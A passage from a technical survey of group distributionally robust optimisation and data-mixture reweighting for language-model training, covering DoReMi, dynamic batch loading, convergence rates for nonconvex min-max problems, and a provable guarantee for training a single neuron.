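Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, a collection of 22 domains, with small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 11% to 0.4%. The worst domain's log-perplexity (average cross-entropy per token) fell from 1.71 to 1.46. All 22 domains improved, including those whose share fell. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 points. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

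These gains came from the weights, not from the model that group DRO had trained. Xie and colleagues discarded the proxy, and in a separate comparison it did badly at the larger size:

| Worst domain's log-perplexity | 280 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original shares | 2.39 | 1.94 |
| Proxy trained with group DRO | 2.33 | 2.11 |
| Ordinary training, DoReMi shares | 2.19 | 1.92 |

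At 1 billion parameters, the proxy model trained with group DRO did worse than an ordinarily trained model, even on its worst domain. The objective was based on excess loss, so the comparison is not exact, but the proxy was also worse in all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying the losses by the weights works less well than sampling the data in those proportions. The 1-billion-parameter proxy also favoured a different collection of web text, which suggests to them that the problem has several local minima.

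### Changing the mixture during training

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, applied the exponential update directly to the model they wanted to keep. They cut the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters, then restored its abilities by training it on 50 billion more tokens from RedPajama, a public text collection with seven domains. The cut had damaged the model's knowledge of C4, a large set of web pages, more than its knowledge of computer code.

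Dynamic batch loading measures the loss on held-out text from each domain at regular intervals. It subtracts a reference loss, replaces negative differences with zero, and uses the results in the exponential update to set each domain's share of the next batches. The reference losses come from a curve fitted to the LLaMA2 models, so the method doesn't need a proxy.

C4's share rose from 15% of the original mixture to 49% of the text used. The domains ended at similar distances from their reference losses, and the model did better on downstream tasks than one trained with the original shares. This is evidence for adaptive shares but does not test extrapolation, which the method does not use.

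### Oscillation or noise?

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, report that DoReMi's weights oscillate strongly throughout training, whereas Xie and colleagues had found most of the variation near the start. Yuan and colleagues attribute the oscillation to noise, so it may not be a reason to extrapolate. Language models usually see each document only once, which means each measurement of a domain's loss uses new text.

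Extrapolation would amplify that noise, and Yuan and colleagues smooth the weights instead. They treat the weights as uncertain and use a small network to predict their distribution from the domain losses. Their objective is also different, since they choose the weights to reduce validation loss rather than to protect the worst domain.

Chen, Lin and colleagues encountered severe noise when they applied group DRO to three domains, mathematics, code and instruction following. They were training one small model to imitate a specialist model in each domain. The domain with the highest measured loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. Apart from occasional spikes, the gap between the worst domain and the next was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise more than half the time. After a burst of high losses in code, the weight on code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high, although code was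 no longer the worst domain.

Extrapolation would not fix this last fault. Under the optimistic exponential update, a one-step spike of size M adds (s + ω)M to the logarithm of a domain's weight before rescaling. The next step subtracts ωM as the spike disappears, leaving sM, just as without extrapolation. A KL penalty towards equal weights makes this remainder fade.

Chen, Lin and colleagues replaced the rule with one that limits the effect of spikes, ignores differences within the noise and measures how far each domain has fallen below its own best level. Over three runs, the new rule beat plain group DRO on five of six benchmarks. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, for example, it raised accuracy from 23.9% to 26.7%. The new rule does not extrapolate, so in this setting handling noise carefully was enough to improve results.

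### Other ways to set the mixture

Other recent methods avoid the min-max game. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how the Allen Institute for AI chose the training mixture for its Olmo 3 models. They train many small models on different fixed mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and pick the mixture with the best prediction. The number of small models grows in proportion to the number of domains, and their standard setting uses 75 for 24 domains. Because each mixture is fixed, the weights can't oscillate. But the method minimises average loss over the test tasks, so gains on some tasks can offset a poor result on another.

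*RegMix-D* (2026) uses a similar prediction formula to change the mixture during training. According to the survey in *DataFlex* (2026), other methods treat the choice of domain as a multi-armed bandit problem, or estimate how training on one domain affects the loss on another. A new rule for group weights therefore has to compete with these methods as well as the exponential update.

Group weights are also used after pretraining. Panaganti and colleagues, who used a moving average of group losses to keep the weights spread out, group mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. A problem therefore changes group as the model improves. They apply the weights to the model's updates without changing how problems are sampled. In their main tests, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by a relative 9% to 13% at three model sizes.

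### The 2026 pretraining experiment

In their language-model experiment, Cao and colleagues modified a training method called dynamic batch loading. They continued training the 1.3-billion-parameter Sheared LLaMA model on six domains of RedPajama, because the books domain was no longer publicly available. The two runs differed only in the rule for the weights, for which the baseline kept the original exponential update.

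They compared average accuracy on 11 tasks at checkpoints between 16.8 and 92.4 million tokens. The new rule was ahead at most of them, by 0.04 to 0.96 points. It reached 47.87% after 33.6 million tokens, and the baseline needed at least half as many tokens again to match that. The largest lead came at the final checkpoint:

| Task | Baseline | New rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 56.39 | 63.64 | +7.25 |
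| LAMBADA | 48.61 | 50.63 | +2.02 |
| PIQA | 70.78 | 71.87 | +1.09 |
| WinoGrande | 54.22 | 55.25 | +1.03 |
| SciQ | 85.00 | 85.90 | +0.90 |
| ARC, challenge set | 29.95 | 30.38 | +0.43 |
| WSC | 36.54 | 36.54 | 0.00 |
| HellaSwag | 54.78 | 54.62 | −0.16 |
| ARC, easy set | 50.00 | 49.83 | −0.17 |
| LogiQA | 28.11 | 27.80 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 23.62 | 22.15 | −1.47 |
| Mean | 48.91 | 49.87 | +0.96 |

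The median difference is only 0.43 points, because most of the gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. About 62% of the correct answers are yes, so a model that always answered yes would beat the baseline by more than five points and come within two points of the new rule. The gain may come from answering yes more often rather than from better reading.

Small differences on the other tasks are hard to interpret because Cao and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Two runs of the same rule with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. The researchers say the results are "not intended as comprehensive empirical validation".

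The run was also very short, covering less than 0.2% of the 50 billion tokens that Xia and colleagues used. Both models still scored far below the finished Sheared LLaMA model's 61.0 on LAMBADA. Cao and colleagues measured the domain losses every 8.4 million tokens, so the rule could change the weights only about ten times before the final test. The model presumably took several gradient steps between changes, and in that case extrapolated weights no longer act like the quadratic penalty that stabilised the two-group example.

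Any real gain might come from the new rule's KL penalty alone, since such a penalty improved group DRO without extrapolation in Khan and colleagues' speech experiment. Separating the effects of the penalty and extrapolation would take several runs of four versions of the rule: with both, with each alone, and with neither. The comparison should also include the worst domain's loss, which the weights are meant to reduce.

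Even a lower worst-domain loss would not show that any group of people benefits. Suppose that 1% of the text in C4 is in one community's dialect, with a loss of 4.0, and the rest has a loss of 2.0. The domain's average loss is 2.02, and lowering the dialect's loss to 2.0 would reduce that average by only 0.02. Domain weights depend on the average, so they can't direct training towards the dialect. *RobustDebias* (2026) comes closer to demographic groups by sorting sentences by whether they contain gendered or religious language. But those groups depend on what a sentence is about, not on who wrote it or who will use the model.

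## What can be guaranteed for any smooth nonconvex loss?

When the loss is nonconvex, finding the model with the lowest worst-group risk is NP-hard in general. Theorists therefore usually aim for a stationary point instead, where no small change in θ lowers the objective to first order, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) do in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Most of these guarantees set no limit on the number of parameters and assume only that the weighted risk F is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved in θ and λ.

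### Measuring progress at a crease

The worst-group risk Φ can have creases even when every group risk is smooth. In *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) explain that this happens at models for which several weightings are equally bad. In the two-group example, with risks 2θ − θ² and 1 − θ²,

Φ(θ) = max(2θ, 1) − θ².

At the best model, θ = 1/2, every weighting gives the same weighted risk. Φ has its crease there, which is why its slope was a poor test of when to stop.

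Smoothness still limits the shape of Φ. A function is weakly convex with constant ρ if adding (ρ/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex. Smooth group risks have this property with ρ at most M, and so does Φ, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. In the example, adding θ² gives max(2θ, 1), so ρ = 2. A weakly convex function can have a kink like that of |θ| at zero, but not like that of −|θ|.

This makes it possible to smooth Φ. For any p above ρ, the Moreau envelope is

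Φ_p(z) = min over θ of [Φ(θ) + (p/2)‖θ − z‖²].

The added term is the proximal term, and z is its centre. Let θ*(z) be the minimiser, which is unique because the expression in brackets is strictly convex. The envelope has a gradient everywhere, even where Φ does not:

∇Φ_p(z) = p(z − θ*(z)).

A model z is optimisation-stationary to accuracy ε if this gradient has length at most ε. Researchers usually set p = 2M. With p = 4, the example gives:

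| Model z | Slope of Φ at z | θ*(z) | Envelope gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | jumps from −1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The envelope gradient is zero at the best model and small close to it. But it is also zero at θ = 1, where the worst-group risk is highest, because Φ is flat there. Smoothing solves the problem of the crease, but a zero gradient can still mean either a minimum or a maximum.

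A small envelope gradient means that θ*(z), which is within ε/p of z, is nearly stationary, though z itself may not be. At a crease, every slope between the two one-sided slopes counts, so θ = 1/2 is stationary because 0 lies between −1 and 1. Because ε limits a gradient rather than a risk, a guarantee with ε = 0.1 does not mean that the worst-group risk is within 0.1 of the best possible.

### Optimisation stationarity and game stationarity

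Optimisation stationarity concerns the model alone. Game stationarity concerns a model and a set of group weights together, and it requires the residual R(θ, λ) to be at most ε, where

R(θ, λ)² = ‖∇_θ F(θ, λ)‖² + dist²((L_1(θ), …, L_K(θ)), N(λ)).

The first term is zero when the weighted risk is flat in θ. The second is the squared distance from the list of group risks to the set N(λ). This set contains every list in which all groups with positive weight have the same value and no other group has a higher value. So the second term is zero exactly when all the weight is on groups tied for the highest risk. If there are only two groups and both have positive weight, the distance is |L_A − L_B|/√2.

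A model can be much closer to game stationarity than to optimisation stationarity. For example, suppose two groups have risks 0.5 + 0.1θ and 0.5 − 0.1θ, with equal weights and θ = 0.1. The weighted risk does not change with θ, and the group risks are 0.51 and 0.49, so R is about 0.014. But Φ has a slope of 0.1 at this model. With p = 1, θ*(0.1) is 0, so the envelope gradient is 0.1, about seven times R. If the slopes and θ are ten times smaller, R falls by a factor of 100 but the envelope gradient falls only by a factor of 10. In this family, optimisation stationarity to accuracy ε therefore requires game stationarity to roughly ε².

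Conversely, finding a model that is nearly optimisation-stationary does not give the group weights needed to pass the game test. At θ = 0.51 in the two-group example, the envelope gradient is only 0.04. The worst weighting for that model puts everything on group A, whose risk has a slope of 0.98, so the model and weighting together fail the game test badly. A weight of 0.51 on group A would pass, but finding it is a separate step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore prove separate guarantees for the two criteria in *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization*.

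### How many noisy gradients?

The oracle complexity of an algorithm is the number of gradient evaluations it needs to reach accuracy ε. Each evaluation uses a random example, so the gradients are noisy. The table gives rates for objectives that are nonconvex in θ and merely concave in λ, a class that includes F because F is linear in λ.

| Method | Structure | Optimisation stationarity | Game stationarity |
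|---|---|---|---|
| SGDA | single loop | 1/ε⁸ | – |
| SAPD+ | nested loops | 1/ε⁶ | – |
| FORMDA | single loop | – | 1/ε^6.5 |
| SPDE | single loop | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁵ |
| VR-SPDE | single loop | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε^4.5 |

Stochastic gradient descent-ascent (SGDA) is the oldest method in the table. It takes larger steps in λ than in θ so that the weights keep up with the model (Gao and Liu, 2025, *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems*). SAPD+ reduced the computation needed by solving a regularised game to a set accuracy before each outer step. SPDE (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) achieves the same rate without an inner solver.

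At ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, SGDA needs 10⁸ evaluations and the newer methods need 10⁶. SPDE needs 10⁵ to reach game stationarity. Halving ε multiplies these counts by 256, 64 and 32 respectively.

The proofs bound the average squared gradient over a whole run, so the guarantee typically applies to a model drawn at random from the run, not to the last model or the one with the best validation score. The group-weighting algorithm of Yang and colleagues, which has a convergence proof for nonconvex losses, also returns a model drawn at random from its run. It combines gradient steps on θ with exponential updates of the weights. In the two-group example, small steps of this kind lead to θ = 0 or θ = 1, both of which are exactly stationary.

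Wu and colleagues prove that 1/ε⁶ is the best rate that zero-respecting algorithms can achieve for optimisation stationarity over this class of problems. These algorithms keep a variable at zero until some gradient has had a nonzero entry for it. In the hard problem used for the proof, the variables form a chain, and each one starts to affect the gradient only after the previous one has become nonzero. A block of dual variables separates any two model parameters, and random noise often hides the next variable in the chain. The envelope gradient stays above ε until the algorithm reaches the last parameter.

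Variance reduction does not overcome this limit. It evaluates the same random example at two successive points, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. This improves the rate from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³ in ordinary nonconvex minimisation, but Song and Xu (2026) show in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction* that the rate for optimisation stationarity in min-max problems remains 1/ε⁶.

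### Buying speed with a penalty on the weights

The rates improve if the objective is strongly concave in λ with constant μ, meaning that its downward curvature is at least μ in every direction of λ. Each model then has a single worst weighting, and the worst-case objective has no creases. In this case, SPDE needs on the order of κ/ε⁴ evaluations, where κ = M/μ. Song and Xu prove a matching lower bound for the ordinary gradient of the objective. *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) shows that such bounds also hold for the envelope gradient.

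F is linear in λ, so the curvature has to come from a penalty. The chi-squared penalty described earlier, with strength ν, gives μ = 2νK. The KL penalty also makes the objective strongly concave, but its gradient grows without limit as a weight approaches zero, which violates the smoothness assumption of these theorems.

The chi-squared penalty lowers the worst-case objective by at most ν(K − 1), which is less than μ/2. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the trade is:

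| μ | Evaluations, κ/ε⁴ | Largest change in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10⁵ | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10⁶ | 0.005 |

The bias leaves the group that needs the most help with the higher risk. With two groups that both keep positive weight, the penalised solution satisfies L_1 − L_2 = 2μ(λ_1 − 1/2). If balancing the two groups' gradients takes a weight of 0.9 on group 1, group 1's risk must stay 0.8μ above group 2's, which is a gap of 0.08 for μ = 0.1. Converging faster to this solution does not help group 1.

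Algorithms for the original objective use the same device with a penalty that depends on ε. Zhang, Xu and So (2026) work out the permissible size in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*. A quadratic penalty of strength μ changes the game residual by at most a multiple of μ, so μ can be proportional to ε. It can change the envelope gradient by a multiple of √μ, so optimisation stationarity requires μ proportional to ε². Putting these values into the strongly concave rates reproduces the rates for SPDE and its variants:

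| Aim | κ grows like | Noisy gradients, κ/ε⁴ | With variance reduction, κ^1.5/ε³ | Exact gradients, √κ/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised objective, fixed μ | constant | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| Game stationarity | 1/ε | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε^4.5 | 1/ε^2.5 |
| Optimisation stationarity | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε³ |

This is also why variance reduction helps with game stationarity but not with optimisation stationarity. Variance reduction removes a factor of 1/ε but introduces a factor of √κ, which is 1/ε in the last row.

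### The moving proximal centre

A penalty on the weights does nothing about the arch in θ, which made gradient descent-ascent leave the best model. SAPD+, SPDE and related methods handle the arch by adding the proximal term from the Moreau envelope to the game itself:

1. Choose a centre z and add (p/2)‖θ − z‖² to the weighted risk. For p above ρ, the sum is convex in θ.
2. Update θ and λ on this better-behaved game.
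3. Move the centre a fraction β of the way towards the new model, by z ← z + β(θ − z), and repeat.

In the two-group example, hold the centre at the solution, z = 1/2, and let u and v again be the distances of θ and λ from 1/2. For small steps, the proximal term changes the rates to

u′ = (2 − p)u − 2v, v′ = 2cu.

The trace of the coefficient matrix falls from 2 to 2 − p, and its determinant remains 4c, which is positive. Both eigenvalues therefore have negative real parts exactly when p is greater than 2, and 2 is also the weak-convexity constant of Φ. With p = 4 and both step sizes equal to 0.1, the error shrinks by 10.6% per step. Extrapolating the weights with ω = 1 gave the same rate, because its quadratic penalty is the same function of θ near the solution.

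In practice nobody knows where the solution is, so the centre has to find it. Suppose that z starts at 0.9 and that the algorithm solves each regularised game exactly before moving the centre all the way to the answer. The first solution is 0.8, the next is 0.6, and the third is 0.5, where the process stops. The worst-group risk falls from 0.99 to 0.96, 0.84 and 0.75. Each move is a gradient step on the envelope, since

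z − (1/p)∇Φ_p(z) = θ*(z).

Solving each game before moving the centre requires nested loops. A single-loop method moves the centre after every update of θ and λ, while θ is still some distance from θ*(z). Zhang, Xu and So write the move as a gradient step on the envelope with step size β/p, plus the error β(θ − θ*(z)). They prove that the progress from the gradient step can offset the error.

The centre must move slowly enough to hold the model back. In the example, with plain descent-ascent steps of 0.1 and p = 4, the total error shrinks by 5.8% per step if the centre moves 5% of the way towards θ each time. If it moves 20% of the way, it follows the model too closely and the error grows by 2.6% per step.

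SPDE and its noiseless counterpart MC-EGM also take a trial step and then a corrected one, as in the extragradient method. They use damped momentum on λ because the penalty gives the game much less curvature in λ than in θ. The extragradient step alone did not stabilise the two-group example, so the proximal term is essential for an arch.

### Exact gradients and a fixed number of groups

Zhang, Xu and So published MC-EGM in September 2026. With exact gradients, it reaches optimisation stationarity after about 1/ε³ evaluations and game stationarity after about 1/ε^2.5. They prove lower bounds with the same exponents for zero-respecting algorithms that may also project onto the permitted sets. Wu and colleagues also obtained the 1/ε³ bound.

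The exponents match, but the constants differ so much that these rates should not be read as running times. Suppose M, the diameter of the dual set and the initial excess of Φ over its minimum are all 1. At ε = 0.001, an algorithm must make about 41,000 evaluations on the hard problem, while the formulas in the guarantee give about 10¹⁵ iterations. At ε = 0.1 they still give more than a billion, although 1/ε³ is only 1,000.

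The lower bounds also leave open the case of a few demographic groups. The hard problem has about 39,000 dual coordinates at ε = 0.001, and more as ε shrinks, whereas F has a fixed number of weights, K. The hard problem is also quadratic in its dual coordinates, while F is linear in its weights.

A classical argument shows that a fixed K does make the noiseless problem easier. The prox-linear method replaces each group risk by its tangent at the current model and chooses the step d that minimises

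max over k of [L_k(θ) + ∇L_k(θ)·d] + (M/2)‖d‖².

Smoothness ensures that Φ(θ + d) is no higher than this minimum, which is at least (M/2)‖d‖² below Φ(θ). Each step with M‖d‖ > ε therefore lowers Φ by more than ε²/(2M), so there can be at most 2MΔ/ε² such steps, where Δ is how far Φ starts above its minimum. Once M‖d‖ ≤ ε, the envelope gradient with p = 2M has norm at most 4.9ε.

The method thus needs on the order of K/ε² group gradients, below the 1/ε³ barrier. With M = Δ = 1 and eight groups, about 37,000 group gradients are enough to reduce the envelope gradient to 0.1. In the two-group example, where the curvature bound is 2, the method follows the same path as before, from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Its drawback is memory use, because each step needs all K gradients at once. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the previous section, eight gradients would take 41.6 GB.

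Smoothed gradient descent-ascent, a single-loop method from 2020, also uses a moving centre but avoids storing them. Gao and Liu give its general rate as 1/ε⁴ iterations. Its rate is faster for the maximum of finitely many functions, but only under additional conditions on the problem.

Noise removes much of this advantage, at least for the prox-linear method. A useful step may lower Φ by only about ε², so the group losses must be accurate to that level, which takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples per group. Over 1/ε² steps, the total is K/ε⁶ loss evaluations. The gradients need an accuracy of only about ε, so K/ε⁴ gradient evaluations are enough. Most of the evaluations therefore go to measuring which group is worst off. In Wu and colleagues' hard problem, too, the noise affects only the gradient in the dual variables. In group training, that gradient is the list of group losses. These lower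 bounds leave open whether some other method can improve on 1/ε⁶ for a fixed number of groups.

### Methods without group weights

Some algorithms eliminate λ before training starts. With a KL penalty of strength ν, the objective becomes the ν ln Z derived earlier, where Z is the mean of exp(L_k(θ)/ν) over the groups. This leaves an ordinary smooth minimisation problem in θ, with no second player. However, a minibatch gives a biased estimate of exp(L_k/ν), even when its estimate of L_k is unbiased. Suppose that a group's true loss is 1, ν = 0.5, and minibatch estimates of the loss are 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The exponentials average 11.4 instead of e² = 7.4, so the group's term is 54% too large on average. Groups with noisier loss estimates would get extra weight simply because of the noise.

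In *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo and Yang (2024) reduce the bias with moving averages of the losses. They study federated learning, where each group is a client, such as a phone or a hospital, and communication is the main bottleneck. Earlier algorithms updated the group weights only in communication rounds, when clients reported to the server. Without λ, each client can update its own loss average, and so its influence on the model, at every step between reports. The KL version needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds of communication.

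A second version replaces the K weights with one threshold s. It minimises

s + (1/m)[(L_1(θ) − s)₊ + … + (L_K(θ) − s)₊]

over θ and s, where (·)₊ turns negative numbers into zero. At the best s, this equals the average risk of the m worst-off groups, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 it gives 0.9 when m = 1 and 0.65 when m = 2. Only groups above the threshold affect the model.

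This objective is still not differentiable everywhere, so Guo and Yang prove convergence to a point near a stationary one. Their algorithm needs about 1/ε⁴ communication rounds and 1/ε⁸ examples per client. They report that DRFA, an earlier algorithm that kept the weights, needs 1/ε¹² rounds and 1/ε¹⁶ examples. At ε = 0.1, their algorithm would need about 10⁴ rounds and DRFA about 10¹².

Jin and colleagues apply the same idea to individual examples instead of groups. Their adversary can give extra weight to any example, subject to a penalty. A single extra variable replaces all these weights in the objective. With a chi-squared penalty, a loss that grows like θ² produces an objective that grows like θ⁴, and the gradient noise is unbounded. To handle this, they fix the length of each step and add momentum, and they prove a rate of 1/ε⁴.

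Removing the dual variable saves a lot when there is one weight per example, but with eight demographic groups it saves only eight numbers. Individual weights also protect the hardest examples, including mislabelled ones, rather than any particular group.

Unlike some other recent federated methods, *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights, which the server updates once per round. The algorithm also allows for errors in each client's own data. But its convergence proof assumes that the loss is convex in θ, so the proof does not cover neural networks.

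### Stationary and useless

In the two-group example, some models pass both tests without minimising the risk of the worst-off group. At θ = 1 with all the weight on group A, the game residual and the envelope gradient are both zero, but group A has a risk of 1, while the best model would give it 0.75. The run of gradient descent-ascent that got stuck there had converged by either definition.

The stuck ReLU neuron described earlier fails in the same way when there are several groups. Suppose it outputs max(0, w), and the correct answer is 1 for everyone in the first group and 2 for everyone in the second. The best output is 1.5, which gives both groups a squared loss of 0.25. At w = −10, the neuron outputs 0 for everyone, and the group risks are 1 and 4. Both gradients are zero, so the game residual is zero when all the weight is on the second group.

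The theorems exclude this neuron because the ReLU's kink at zero makes its loss non-smooth. Replacing the ReLU with the smooth function ln(1 + eʷ) changes little. At w = −10, the output is about 0.00005 and the gradient of group 2's risk is −0.00018. The neuron still passes both tests at ε = 0.001 with a worst-group risk of 4.

The same can happen inside a large network. If a hidden ReLU neuron is inactive on every training example, the gradient for its incoming connections is zero in every group. Group weights only multiply these gradients, so no weighting, extrapolated or not, can reactivate the neuron.

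## When can training provably approach the best worst-group risk?

A dead neuron can be a stationary point even when its risk is high, so proving that training approaches the best worst-group risk takes more than smoothness. Convexity of the loss is enough. In the main result for a nonconvex loss, Cao and colleagues proved that a group-weighting algorithm trains a single neuron in polynomial time to a risk within a constant factor of the best, plus a small error ε. The constant is enormous, but the proof shows what can replace convexity.

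### One neuron and K groups

A neuron with activation function σ predicts σ(w·x) from the inputs x. The vector w takes the place of θ, and its length may not exceed a set radius W. The group risk is

L_k(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y)²], with (x, y) drawn from group k.

The labels y can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary to mislead the learner. The objective is the penalised one from before, with a KL or chi-squared penalty D whose strength ν may be zero.

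The activation function must be convex, zero at zero and never decreasing. Its slope must be at most β everywhere and at least α for positive inputs. The ReLU meets these conditions with α = β = 1, but a sigmoid does not because it levels off. Even with a convex activation, the squared loss is not convex in w, as the flat stretch of the ReLU's loss showed.

Let w* be the neuron that solves the penalised problem. The benchmark is its risk on its own worst group,

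OPT_m = max over k of L_k(w*).

Without a penalty, OPT_m is the lowest worst-group risk of any permitted neuron. With the KL penalty, OPT_m can exceed that risk by up to ν ln K, because the penalty can lower the worst-case objective by at most that amount.

OPT_m can be large even when every label is perfectly predictable. Suppose a single input x has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the label is σ(x) in group 1 and σ(2x) in group 2, where σ is the ReLU. A neuron σ(wx) fits group 1 perfectly with w = 1 and group 2 perfectly with w = 2. The best compromise is w = 1.5, which gives both groups a risk of 0.125.

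We can't expect a polynomial-time algorithm to get within ε of OPT_m, because that is already too hard with one group, as explained earlier. Cao and colleagues therefore aim for a neuron with ‖w − w*‖² ≤ C × OPT_m + ε, where C does not depend on the number of inputs or groups.

### What the inputs must look like

The labels are unrestricted, but the inputs must satisfy two conditions in every group. One is a tail condition, which limits extreme values. For every unit vector u and every r ≥ 1, the share of people in the group with |u·x| ≥ r must be at most e^(−r/B). With B = 1, at most 0.7% of a group may have |u·x| above 5, and at most 0.005% above 10. Gaussian inputs satisfy this easily, but raw incomes might not.

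The margin condition ensures that errors in w are detectable from the data. It requires that, for any direction w, the people with w·x ≥ γ‖w‖ are numerous and varied enough that the mean of (u·x)², counting everyone else as zero, is at least ζ for every unit vector u. For standard Gaussian inputs, γ = 0.6 allows ζ = 0.27.

This condition excludes some ordinary modelling choices. An input that is the same for everyone in a group always violates it, because nobody in the group has a value of the opposite sign. So the neuron can't use the usual constant input as an intercept or take group membership as an input. Inputs that are never negative, such as age, also violate the condition unless they are centred first.

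The margin condition also rules out the earlier dead neuron, which was inactive on all the data, because some people in every group activate the neuron whatever direction w has.

### A gradient for inactive neurons

Even then, a neuron can be inactive on the examples that matter most. The gradient of the squared loss on one example is 2(σ(w·x) − y)σ′(w·x)x, and for an inactive ReLU the slope σ′ is zero. The algorithm therefore replaces the slope with its upper bound β:

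v(w; x, y) = 2β(σ(w·x) − y)x.

This is the surrogate gradient. For the stuck neuron with w = −1, input 1 and correct answer 1, the true gradient is 0 but the surrogate gradient is −2. Small descent steps therefore increase w until it reaches the solution, w = 1.

Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* that the surrogate is the exact gradient of another, convex function. That function's minimum can be in a different place from the minimum of the risk. Suppose that x is ½ or −½ with equal chance and the correct answer is always 1. With the ReLU, the best choices are w = 2 and w = −2, which are right for half the people and have a risk of 0.5. The algorithm starts at w = 0, where the surrogate gradients are −1 and 1. They cancel, so it stays there with a risk of 1, twice the best. Ordinary gradient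 descent from w = 1 would have reached w = 2. The constant factor in the theorem has to allow for such gaps between the risk reached and the best risk.

### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm starts with w_0 = 0 and equal group weights. It uses step sizes a_1, a_2, … that grow over time, and A_t is the sum of the first t of them. Step t has four parts:

1. Extrapolate the weights: λ̄ = λ_{t−1} + (a_{t−1}/a_t)(λ_{t−1} − λ_{t−2}).
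2. Average the surrogate gradient at w_{t−1} within each group, and add up the K averages with weights λ̄ to get g.
3. Move the neuron to w_t = w_{t−1} − a_t g/(1 + c_1A_t/2), and shorten w_t if its length exceeds W.
4. Measure the group risks at w_t, and choose the λ_t that maximises a_t[F(w_t, λ) − νD(λ)] minus (ν_0 + νA_{t−1}) times the divergence of λ from λ_{t−1}.

The constant c_1 comes from the tail and margin conditions, and ν_0 = ε/(4K). Part 3 is a proximal step that minimises the linear function a_t g·w plus a quadratic penalty for moving away from w_{t−1}. The penalty grows with A_t, so the steps on w do not grow as fast as a_t.

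With the KL penalty, repeated substitution turns part 4 into a single formula. Each weight λ_k is proportional to

exp([a_1L_k(w_1) + … + a_tL_k(w_t)]/(ν_0 + νA_t)).

When ν is positive and A_t is large, the formula is close to the softmax with temperature ν described earlier, applied to an average of each group's risks over the whole run. The average gives later models more weight because the step sizes grow. When ν = 0, the denominator stays at ν_0 and the formula is the ordinary exponential update with step size a_t/ν_0.

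Every step uses all the training examples from every group, so the theorem does not cover minibatches, which large-scale training relies on.

### The guarantee

Given enough examples from each group, the final neuron satisfies, with high probability,

‖w_n − w*‖ ≤ C_3(√OPT_m + √ε), with C_3 = 31β√B/c_1,

after a number of steps on the order of the smaller of log(1/ε)/√ν and √K/ε. This is a statement about the last neuron, not about an average or a random draw from the run.

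Ignoring constant factors, the formulas for eight groups and ε = 0.01 give 283 steps without a penalty and 15 with ν = 0.1. The penalty reduces the number of steps only when ν is above about 0.0003.

The step sizes explain these rates, because the influence of the starting point shrinks like 1/A_n. With a penalty, the algorithm can increase a_t by a fixed percentage at each step, so A_n grows exponentially. Otherwise, a_t grows in proportion to t, so A_n grows like n².

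The rates are similar to those for convex losses. Mehta and colleagues need log(1/ε) steps when the objective is strongly convex in the model and strongly concave in the weights, 1/√ε when it is strongly convex in the model only, and 1/ε when it is neither. The neuron has a property much like strong convexity, but without a penalty its rate is 1/ε rather than 1/√ε. The difference comes from ν_0, which Cao and colleagues make proportional to ε so that the neuron does not move too far during training. A small ν_0 lets the weights change quickly, so the proof requires smaller step sizes.

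### Sharpness replaces convexity

The proof first shows that the risk must rise far from w*. Expanding the square gives, for any neuron w,

L_k(w) − L_k(w*) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))²] + 2E[(σ(w*·x) − y)(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))].

The tail and margin conditions imply that the first term on the right is at least c_1‖w − w*‖². The second term can be negative, but its absolute value is at most 2β√(6B × OPT_m) × ‖w − w*‖. If ‖w − w*‖ is greater than 2β√(6B × OPT_m)/c_1, the first term outweighs the second, so every group k has a higher risk at w than its risk at w*, L_k(w*).

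Optimisation researchers call this growth sharpness. In the two-group example with concave risks, the weighted risk fell on both sides of the best model, and gradient descent-ascent drifted away. Under sharpness, this can happen only close to w*. Within that radius, the risk can still have several minima, as in the example where the answer is always 1 and both w = 2 and w = −2 are best.

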